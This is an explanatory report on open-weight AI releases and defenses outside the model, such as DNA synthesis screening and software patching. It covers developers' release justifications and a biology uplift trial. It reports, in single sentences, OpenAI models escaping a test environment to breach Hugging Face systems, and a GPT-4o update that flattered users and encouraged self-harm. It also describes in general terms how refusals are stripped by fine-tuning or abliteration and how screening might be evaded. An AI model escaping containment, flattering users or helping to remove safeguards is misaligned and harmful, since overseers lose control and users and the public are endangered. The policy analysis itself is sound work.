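# What open-weight AI developers contribute to defenses against misuse

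## Defenses that work outside an AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Customers of a closed model instead send their requests to computers the developer controls. Publishing weights lets researchers study a model from the inside, hospitals run one without sending patient records elsewhere, and small companies build on work they could never have paid for. But the developer cannot control what people do with the weights afterwards.

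Many developers defend publishing model weights by saying that someone else can stop misuse at a later step. Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders, and software maintainers can fix the flaws that an attacker would exploit. What developers have contributed to those defenses is a separate question, and answering it requires knowing how the defenses work and which of the things developers give away would still hinder an attacker who already has the weights.

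### Why published weights lose their safeguards

People often call these models open source, although most releases contain the weights without the training data or training code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore use the narrower term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their account of the risks is of special interest because staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

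The developer of a closed model typically combines several defenses, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A guard model, a small classifier, labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not, and the service blocks those that aren't allowed. The developer also monitors how customers use the service and closes the accounts of those who break its rules.

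Publishing the weights weakens all of these defenses. Account monitoring stops because people who run the weights on their own machines have no account. The guard model is a separate program, so it works only if the person running the model chooses to install it. Casper and colleagues think such tools are very valuable to release alongside the weights, but also trivial to disable.

Refusal training is built into a model's weights, so removing it takes a little work. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals. With the right prompts, an attacker can get the model to write those examples. People also share models that have already lost their refusals through a process known as abliteration. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site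 for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Many of those may be variants of the same few base models, and the count doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is, but it suggests that a person who wants a model without refusals can often just download one.

A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else, as Tse and colleagues observe. This weakens the reassurance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though that is surely true of individuals. Tse and colleagues see size as a better barrier, because the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

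Developers also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

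Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lasts longer than other safeguards inside the model, because the model never learns the material and a later user has nothing to switch back on. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the most durable defenses now available. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. In their view, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics, and one test on gpt-oss found it ineffective. A user can also supply the missing information through a prompt or a search tool. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers.

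### How a supplier screens a DNA order

The genome of the smallpox virus is freely available online, and in 2017 scientists rebuilt its close relative horsepox from synthetic DNA, as Stewart recounts in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. An AI model may help someone plan such work, but it cannot make the DNA. Most people have to order it from a supplier, which makes DNA synthesis a chokepoint, a step outside the AI model where someone else can stop a misuser. Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping.

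A customer first opens an account with a supplier and submits the DNA sequence they want made. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) places a basic identity check when the account is opened and a check of shipping and payment details when the order is placed. On a form from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, customers give their name, email, phone number, address, institution and website, and state whether they will use the DNA themselves. Some suppliers add delivery rules. Eurofins Genomics does not ship to P.O. boxes and requires a signature on delivery, according to its page *Gene Synthesis Safety & Regulatory Compliance*.

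Software then compares the sequence with known sequences of concern, which may encode pathogens or toxins. It usually looks for the best match and flags the order if the closest known relative of the DNA belongs to a controlled organism. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main suppliers' association, members also check the proteins that the DNA could encode, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. This matters because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Pathogens share many harmless housekeeping genes with other organisms, so a flagged order is not necessarily dangerous. Several screening tools therefore sort their matches into higher and lower concern, but someone still has to review the doubtful cases. When the US government invited comments on its screening guidance,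 many respondents named expert review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

When an order is flagged, the supplier checks whether the customer is a legitimate scientist and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of guidance from 2024 and found that all of them call for both checks, with evidence such as publications and institutional affiliation. In practice, customers asked to describe their intended use often write only "research purposes". Some reputable laboratories have no biosafety officer who could vouch for a project, and legitimate researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which a crude check would count against them.

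The supplier then decides whether to ship, ask for more evidence or refuse. Eurofins Genomics reserves the right to reject an order with a regulated sequence and to inform regulators and the police. Suppliers have no agreed definition of a legitimate customer, so two of them could reach different decisions on the same order. Carter and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether shipping to a home address is ever appropriate.

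The last defense is record-keeping. Eurofins Genomics keeps the sequence and customer details of every quote request and order for at least four years. The 2024 US framework asked suppliers to keep records and report potentially illegitimate orders for sequences of concern, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Records help investigators after the fact, but each supplier holds only its own. A buyer who splits a dangerous sequence among several companies may not reveal enough to any one of them to raise an alarm. In 2024, Rose and colleagues listed a secure system for sharing flags between suppliers, but only as a future proposal.

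The other weakness is that screening doesn't cover every supplier or buyer. Consortium members, who screen voluntarily, account for most of the world market, but a buyer can still look for a company outside the group. No country required screening when Rose and colleagues wrote. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the United States has since adopted a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but the policy doesn't cover private buyers. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which removes the shipping step. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. It also sets a target for 90% of providers to identify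 sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

Some DNA suppliers don't screen orders, partly because of the cost. Suppliers that screen have to pay experts, an expense their competitors avoid, and this disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper.

### How a software patch reaches a machine

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its developers never intended. Someone must find the flaw before it can be fixed, by reading the code or by feeding the program unusual inputs until it misbehaves. A well-meaning finder then reports it privately to the maintainers. Many companies publish rules for such reports. For instance, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab promises in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to work with outside researchers to verify, fix and responsibly disclose flaws.

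The maintainers then write the patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and check that it breaks nothing else. After that, everyone who runs the program has to install it. This last step is easy to overlook because it involves no discovery, but a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes any machine without it an easier target than before.

In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The researchers ran their tests on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. It adds that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure that suppliers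 use them. The fix was quick because only a handful of companies make the tools. Installing fixes takes much longer when software has thousands of separate operators. AI models can plausibly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but installation depends on people who may have no dealings with an AI developer.

### A test for outside defenses

An outside defense is a measure that still works after an attacker has downloaded a model's weights, run them on private hardware and removed every safeguard.

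A guard model can't stop an attacker who runs the AI model on their own machine, because the attacker has no reason to run a classifier that would block their requests. Even if the classifier stayed in place, it could not stop anyone from retraining the model behind it, a limit that *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. Z.ai acknowledges in its framework with Concordia AI that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-ons, but credits them with preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated users and giving other companies a starting point for their own safety systems. A bank that puts a guard model in front of its own chatbot protects that chatbot, but the guard model does not protect the bank from a criminal who runs a different copy of the AI model elsewhere.

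A software patch protects a machine even if the attacker's AI model can write a perfect attack on the patched flaw, because the machine no longer has that flaw. Other flaws remain, and the attacker can use the same model to look for them.

Synthesis screening also still applies when a model's safeguards are removed, because the supplier checks the sequence, name and address on an order and needs no information about the model. An attacker can still use the model to evade the check, by disguising a sequence or writing a believable research purpose, and may avoid synthesis entirely. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, stresses that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. How many attackers screening stops depends on its coverage and upkeep.

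Tse and colleagues consider these defenses when deciding whether a model should be published. They count cybersecurity and mandatory DNA checks as "societal resilience", and consider a release unacceptable when the danger it creates exceeds what a society can absorb. By that standard, a model that is unacceptable to publish when few DNA suppliers screen orders could be acceptable once most of them do.

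### What developers can give, and which developers

Rose and colleagues propose these remedies for governments: free or low-cost screening tools, financial support for suppliers that screen, better genome databases, and a legal mandate. An AI company could also offer much of this, and the list corresponds closely to four kinds of contribution.

Tools are software that a developer gives away. Some, like the guard models in Meta's Purple Llama collection, are optional safeguards, while programs that find flaws or check DNA orders can serve outside defenses. Money covers grants to researchers, screening organizations and software maintainers, and it can pay for expert review and upkeep that nobody else wants to fund. Data or model access lets defenders prepare for what a new model can do. Z.ai, for example, had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published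 the weights. The value of that early access depends on what the partners could fix before the release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines Lab, also lists staged releases and support for defenders as ways to prepare the world for a release that nobody can undo. Public support means backing a defense in testimony, letters or lobbying. It costs little, but it may be the most important contribution to DNA screening, where a legal requirement would end the disadvantage for suppliers that already screen.

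The developers covered here are Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Several also sell closed models. For example, OpenAI publishes gpt-oss but charges for access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google publishes Gemma but charges for Gemini. These companies have reasons to support DNA screening apart from their open weights, since a paying customer could also try to misuse a closed model. A grant from OpenAI to a biosecurity project is therefore not necessarily a contribution on behalf of gpt-oss. The link is stronger if the company announces the grant as part of an open release, or if the grant prepares defenders for a danger that the published weights add. The grant supports the defense even without such a link.

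## What developers say when they publish weights

A release justification is the set of reasons a developer gives in public for publishing a model's weights. These reasons appear in blog posts, letters to policymakers, safety reports and model cards (the documentation that accompanies a model). Such documents are good evidence of what a company has claimed and promised, but weaker evidence of why it acted, since a company can sincerely believe that open models make the world safer and also expect to profit from them.

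Most of the companies mention defenses that could stop misuse after a release. They differ on who should run those defenses and whether they will do any of the work themselves.

### Meta's argument from equal access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the company's case for publishing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a post that accompanied the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch people who use smaller ones. He expected hostile states to steal closed models anyway, so he wanted American companies to publish theirs and work closely with the US government.

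The outside defenders in this argument are anyone with more computers than the attacker, which could include Meta protecting Facebook or a national cybersecurity agency protecting a power grid. Zuckerberg did not discuss the companies that screen DNA orders. Meta contributed mostly before release, by testing its models and having people try to make them misbehave. It also offered Llama Guard to anyone.

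Zuckerberg also proposed judging harm by whether a model helps someone more than information they could quickly find with a search engine. This is a version of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The choice of which existing tools to compare against matters a great deal, and Meta later used different ones.

In early 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework set out when the company would hold a model back. The framework followed a pledge Meta had signed in May 2024 and covered future models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. It listed catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill obtaining known biological weapons, and sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. In a post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the threshold for cyberattacks was very high and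 the commitments were very general.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta was thus already cautious about open releases before it kept its Muse Spark model closed the following spring.

### What OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 mainly by arguing that the model's capabilities were limited. In the model card, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that it could not then stop them. So OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that even this version fell short of "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, at least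 one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version.

OpenAI had also removed hazardous material from the training data. According to the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, focusing especially on biosecurity knowledge.

OpenAI tested the model in roughly the form a malicious user would run, so its findings are better evidence than a promise. They are still the developer's judgment of its own model, and they could become outdated if fine-tuning methods improve while the weights remain in circulation.

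The case for release depended little on outside defenses, because a model that adds almost no danger leaves DNA suppliers and software maintainers facing about the same risk as before. OpenAI told companies building on gpt-oss that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections around its closed models. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the published models. The prizes could reveal more of the models' weaknesses, but companies can choose whether to add the safeguards.

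### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Bloomberg that the model had entered high-risk areas early in training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

Meta's safety documents are consistent with this explanation. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document that same month, Meta first rates a model without safeguards. If the rating is "high", meaning that deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the standards apply to open and closed models alike.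 But Meta assumes a stronger attacker for open models. Someone attacking a closed model can send it cleverly worded requests, while someone with the weights can also retrain it, so safeguards that meet the standards for a closed release may not meet them for an open one.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Without safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute to the attacks it considered. The safeguards were refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring for suspicious behavior over long periods. Muse Spark refused or answered safely in 98% of cases on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, but Meta tested the complete service. If Meta had released the weights, only the refusals built into the model would have come with them.

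Even with the weights closed, an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several messages got past Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered harmful requests in general, so it doesn't measure the failure rate for biology.

One comparison in the report makes the decision look less obvious, because someone who couldn't download Muse Spark could have used an open model for much the same purpose. Meta measured how well Muse Spark and three unnamed open models handle the bottlenecks that normally stop an attack. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3.

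Meta's framework counts an outcome as "net new" if people could not bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. A rival's open model is general-purpose AI, so its existence does not take an outcome off Meta's list or excuse a release. This baseline is stricter than the one OpenAI used when it compared gpt-oss with models already in circulation.

Meta also had a business reason to keep the weights private. In his 2024 post, Zuckerberg explained that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue. By August 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.2, a later version, and DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a discount of more than 90% for customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. The safety finding and the commercial interest both favored a closed release, and the public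 documents can't show how much each influenced the decision.

Under the framework, Meta may also consider other barriers to misuse when it estimates how dangerous a model is, including limits on an attacker's access to restricted materials and laboratories. Screening of DNA synthesis orders is one such barrier. If more suppliers screened their orders, Meta could reasonably rate the same model as less dangerous and find it easier to publish, though the suppliers and their funders would have paid for the screening.

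For cybersecurity, Meta says that if a model becomes very good at finding software flaws, it will study whether attackers or defenders gain more, and will consider giving early or special access to major software providers, open-source projects and security firms. It names its Llama Defender program as a way to give that access. It also points to AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval, tests that help people build AI for fixing flaws and for security monitoring. The promise to "consider" special access is weak, but a software maintainer could at least ask Meta for it. For chemical and biological risks, the mitigations Meta describes are refusals and systems that block harmful outputs.

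The cyber commitments soon mattered more. In April, Meta had rated cyber risk "moderate or lower", but in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, it could no longer rule out that, without safeguards, the risk was "high" in either cybersecurity or biology and chemistry.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026. The letter urges US policymakers not to restrict open models. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

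The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. In response, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI for hacking, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. They also argue that many teams working with open models would find and fix more flaws. In this account, the outside defense is the work of everyone who protects a computer system.

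The letter contains no argument about biological weapons. This is a serious omission, because a DNA supplier does not become safer just by having the same AI model as its customers.

In the letter, the signatories promise no money, staff or tools for the defenders they describe. They ask policymakers to fund computing power for startups and researchers, as well as shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". A letter to policymakers naturally consists of requests, and some signatories support defenders elsewhere. CrowdStrike, for example, hosts the data for CyberSOCEval.

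Many signatories also have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. The arguments may still be correct, but readers can't tell from the letter whether the signatories would have made them without those interests.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on August 10, 2026, extends his 2024 argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. He writes that one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to strengthen every system. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models too. As evidence, he says companies had used open models to patch flaws during security incidents such as the one at Hugging Face that summer.

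He proposes that companies building the most advanced models commit significant technical resources to helping the government protect critical infrastructure. They would give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers who can use them to find and patch flaws. They would also help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems.

The second proposal could be a real help to outside defenders, depending on how much time they get. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, so in most cases defenders would have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them installed before the model was ready to release. He allows that a longer delay may make sense when American companies are well ahead. The essay gives no date for Meta to start sharing unfinished models, and no number of engineers.

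Zuckerberg is more hesitant about biology. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear, and he thinks AI companies should meanwhile keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models.

The rest of the biological passage is about government. Zuckerberg wants policy to focus on limiting "the physical production and distribution of harmful materials", because he expects physical components to be easier to control than knowledge. He also wants faster approval of new treatments, so society can respond more quickly to new diseases. His reasoning about physical materials is close to the usual argument for synthesis screening, and a law requiring suppliers to check DNA orders would fit it. But he never mentions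 DNA synthesis or screening in the essay, and he commits Meta to nothing specific on biological defense.

The essay is much more concrete on other subjects. Meta promises a fund for communities near its data centers and sets a goal of restoring twice the water it uses in areas where water is scarce. It also says that it will soon resume publishing some open models, and that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This oversight may well improve Meta's release decisions, but it doesn't help a DNA supplier or a software maintainer once the weights are public.

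The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that, in an interview about the essay, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for companies to train more advanced models and not release them, but added that Meta doesn't open-source everything either. Both remarks can be true if "release" includes a closed product that the public can use, as Muse Spark was in April.

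### Muse Glimmer and the weights of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. According to Artificial Analysis's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it was the company's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier. Glimmer is a small model that runs on a good home computer. It scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2.

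Meta gives its reasons for this release in the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces. Meta considered Glimmer too weak to fall under its framework but assessed it anyway, and rated it "moderate or lower" in every category. It tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry directly, but based its ratings for cyber risk and loss of control on Glimmer being broadly weaker than the original Muse Spark.

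Meta also makes a marginal-risk argument in the model card. Glimmer did about as well as other open models of its size and worse than larger ones, so Meta thought it "unlikely to materially enable new threats". On all six biology and chemistry tests in the card, Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory, for example, Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 48%. These results support publishing Glimmer, but the baseline is now other companies' open models, so each powerful model published makes the next one easier to justify.

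Kimi K3 did better than the original Muse Spark on three of the same six tests and worse on the other three. So by August, anyone could download a model with roughly the biological knowledge of the one Meta had kept closed in April. The tests measure knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which were only part of the basis for Meta's "high" rating. But by the reasoning Meta applied to Glimmer, the case for withholding Muse Spark had weakened.

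On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, about 27 times that of Glimmer. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own. Meta also said the model had met release criteria based on a framework that Mint calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

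Extra safety training can make refusals harder to remove, and the central question for this release is how much harder. Under the April framework, an open model's safeguards have to withstand further training by others. Meta also made such training easier, for good commercial and scientific reasons. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning on the day of the release.

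Muse Spark Open's size protects it less than one might expect, although Tse and colleagues trusted size more than refusals as a barrier. The model can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Retraining it takes far more equipment, but someone with two of these expensive computers could run a copy whose refusals someone else had already removed.

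### Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai

Mistral, the French developer, relies on the July letter's argument that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers have. Its early releases came with few protections. In 2023, Mistral wrote in the model card for the version of Mistral 7B tuned to follow instructions that the model had no moderation mechanisms, which in effect left the safeguards to whoever deployed it. Mistral invited the community to help develop such mechanisms.

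DeepSeek described its protections in more detail in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The company rated the model alone as moderately safe, about the same as GPT-4o, and much safer when combined with a separate system that filters risky conversations. DeepSeek runs that system in its own service, but people who download R1 have no filter unless they build or install one themselves.

Z.ai is the most explicit about relying on defenses outside the model, since its framework with Concordia AI makes them part of the decision to publish. By Z.ai's reasoning, a developer would have to know how many DNA suppliers screen their orders before publishing a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Meta also takes into account barriers such as restricted materials, but it does not make their strength a condition for publishing.

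The early security testing of GLM-5.3 was a concrete step toward this in cybersecurity. The framework describes how a developer should decide, so we would need other evidence, such as a dated assessment of DNA screening, to show that Z.ai had applied the same reasoning to biology before a particular release.

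## What the argument requires of a developer

Developers justify these releases with three arguments, which they often combine, although any one of them could be right even if the others were wrong.

The barrier argument has two premises. The first is that a misuser who gets help from a model must still pass a step that someone else controls, such as ordering DNA. The second is that this step stops nearly everyone, whatever model they used. If both are true, publishing the weights leads to little extra harm. In support of the first premise, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, writes that dangerous designs "still need to pass through the physical world". The second premise is less certain. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA have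 screening that outsiders can identify.

According to the defender argument, published weights reach attackers and defenders alike, and defenders gain at least as much from them because they have more computing power and know their own systems. A release would therefore leave the public no worse off and perhaps safer. But a hospital with no security staff gains very little from even an excellent model.

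According to the marginal-risk argument, people intent on misuse can already use search engines, textbooks and earlier AI models, and a new model helps them only slightly more. If a developer is responsible only for that additional help, the release is acceptable.

### The marginal-risk framework

Much of this reasoning goes back to two works from early 2024. One of them, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), presents a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models, older technology or another reference point. The paper, whose 25 authors included researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, proposes six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse.

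Kapoor and colleagues applied a six-step risk analysis to attackers who find software flaws automatically. The first step is to name the threat, here attackers ranging from lone hackers to states. The second is to assess the risk that exists without open models, which was already considerable because attackers had long used free tools to find flaws. The third is to list existing defenses, such as rewards for people who report flaws. The fourth is to ask what risk open models add. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with such models. The fifth is to consider how easily defenses could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to improve OSS-Fuzz, a popular tool for finding flaws. The last is to state the assumptions behind the analysis.

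The conclusion that the marginal risk was low rested on three assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. A developer can help make the first two true by giving defenders early access and paying for some of their work. The evidence has also aged. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to breach Hugging Face's systems. Those models were closed, but the incident makes automated attacks much harder to treat as hypothetical.

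The same steps gave a very different result for sexual images of people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. These images had already caused documented harm, and the available defenses were weak.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said the gaps did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show added risk. Missing evidence of added risk also doesn't show that a release is safe. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

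Developers cannot make a release decision from the framework alone, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers can use it to identify a useful outside defense, but they would still have to coordinate with the people who run it.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broader case for defenses outside the model. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email, which lures someone to a malicious link, is itself an ordinary email, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work better because they act where the attacker uses the model's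 output. On biological weapons, they say that the information is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want red teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, to warn outside defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. They doubt that developers will do it well on their own, because a company that finds its model is good at hacking, and can't prevent that use, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model. For this reason, they want independent groups to lead the testing.

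### Comparing each model with the last

When developers compare a release with rival open models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, the total risk can climb even if each release adds little. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects decisions that depend on comparing a developer's open releases with its earlier ones.

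OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that how much capability a release adds depends on which model it is compared with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss did about as well overall as o3, OpenAI's own closed model, and better than DeepSeek's open R1. The release therefore added little capability compared with o3 but more compared with R1, which is the fairer comparison for an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring.

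According to the 2025 safety report, stronger defenses in society could also keep marginal risk low as models improve. This is consistent with Meta's practice of considering outside barriers when it rates a model.

### A laboratory test of the barrier

The barrier argument is stronger if the laboratory work is hard even for someone with the right materials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized controlled trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use AI models. After safety training, all participants had to work out the techniques for themselves, including which materials to choose from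 a list that contained irrelevant ones.

The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into small loops called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

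AI users did better on some individual tasks. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. AI helped less with plasmids, because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

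The trial supports the barrier argument for beginners, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied all the equipment and materials, so the trial did not test the ordering step, where DNA screening happens. It also did not test what AI does for trained biologists.

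The AI models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, which makes them a better stand-in for open-weight models without safeguards. But they are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

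Experts had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the virologists' median was 40%. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

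The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large AI developers work together on safety and security, helped pay for the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The grant helped outsiders learn how strong the barrier is, which is useful but doesn't strengthen it.

### Anthropic's objection

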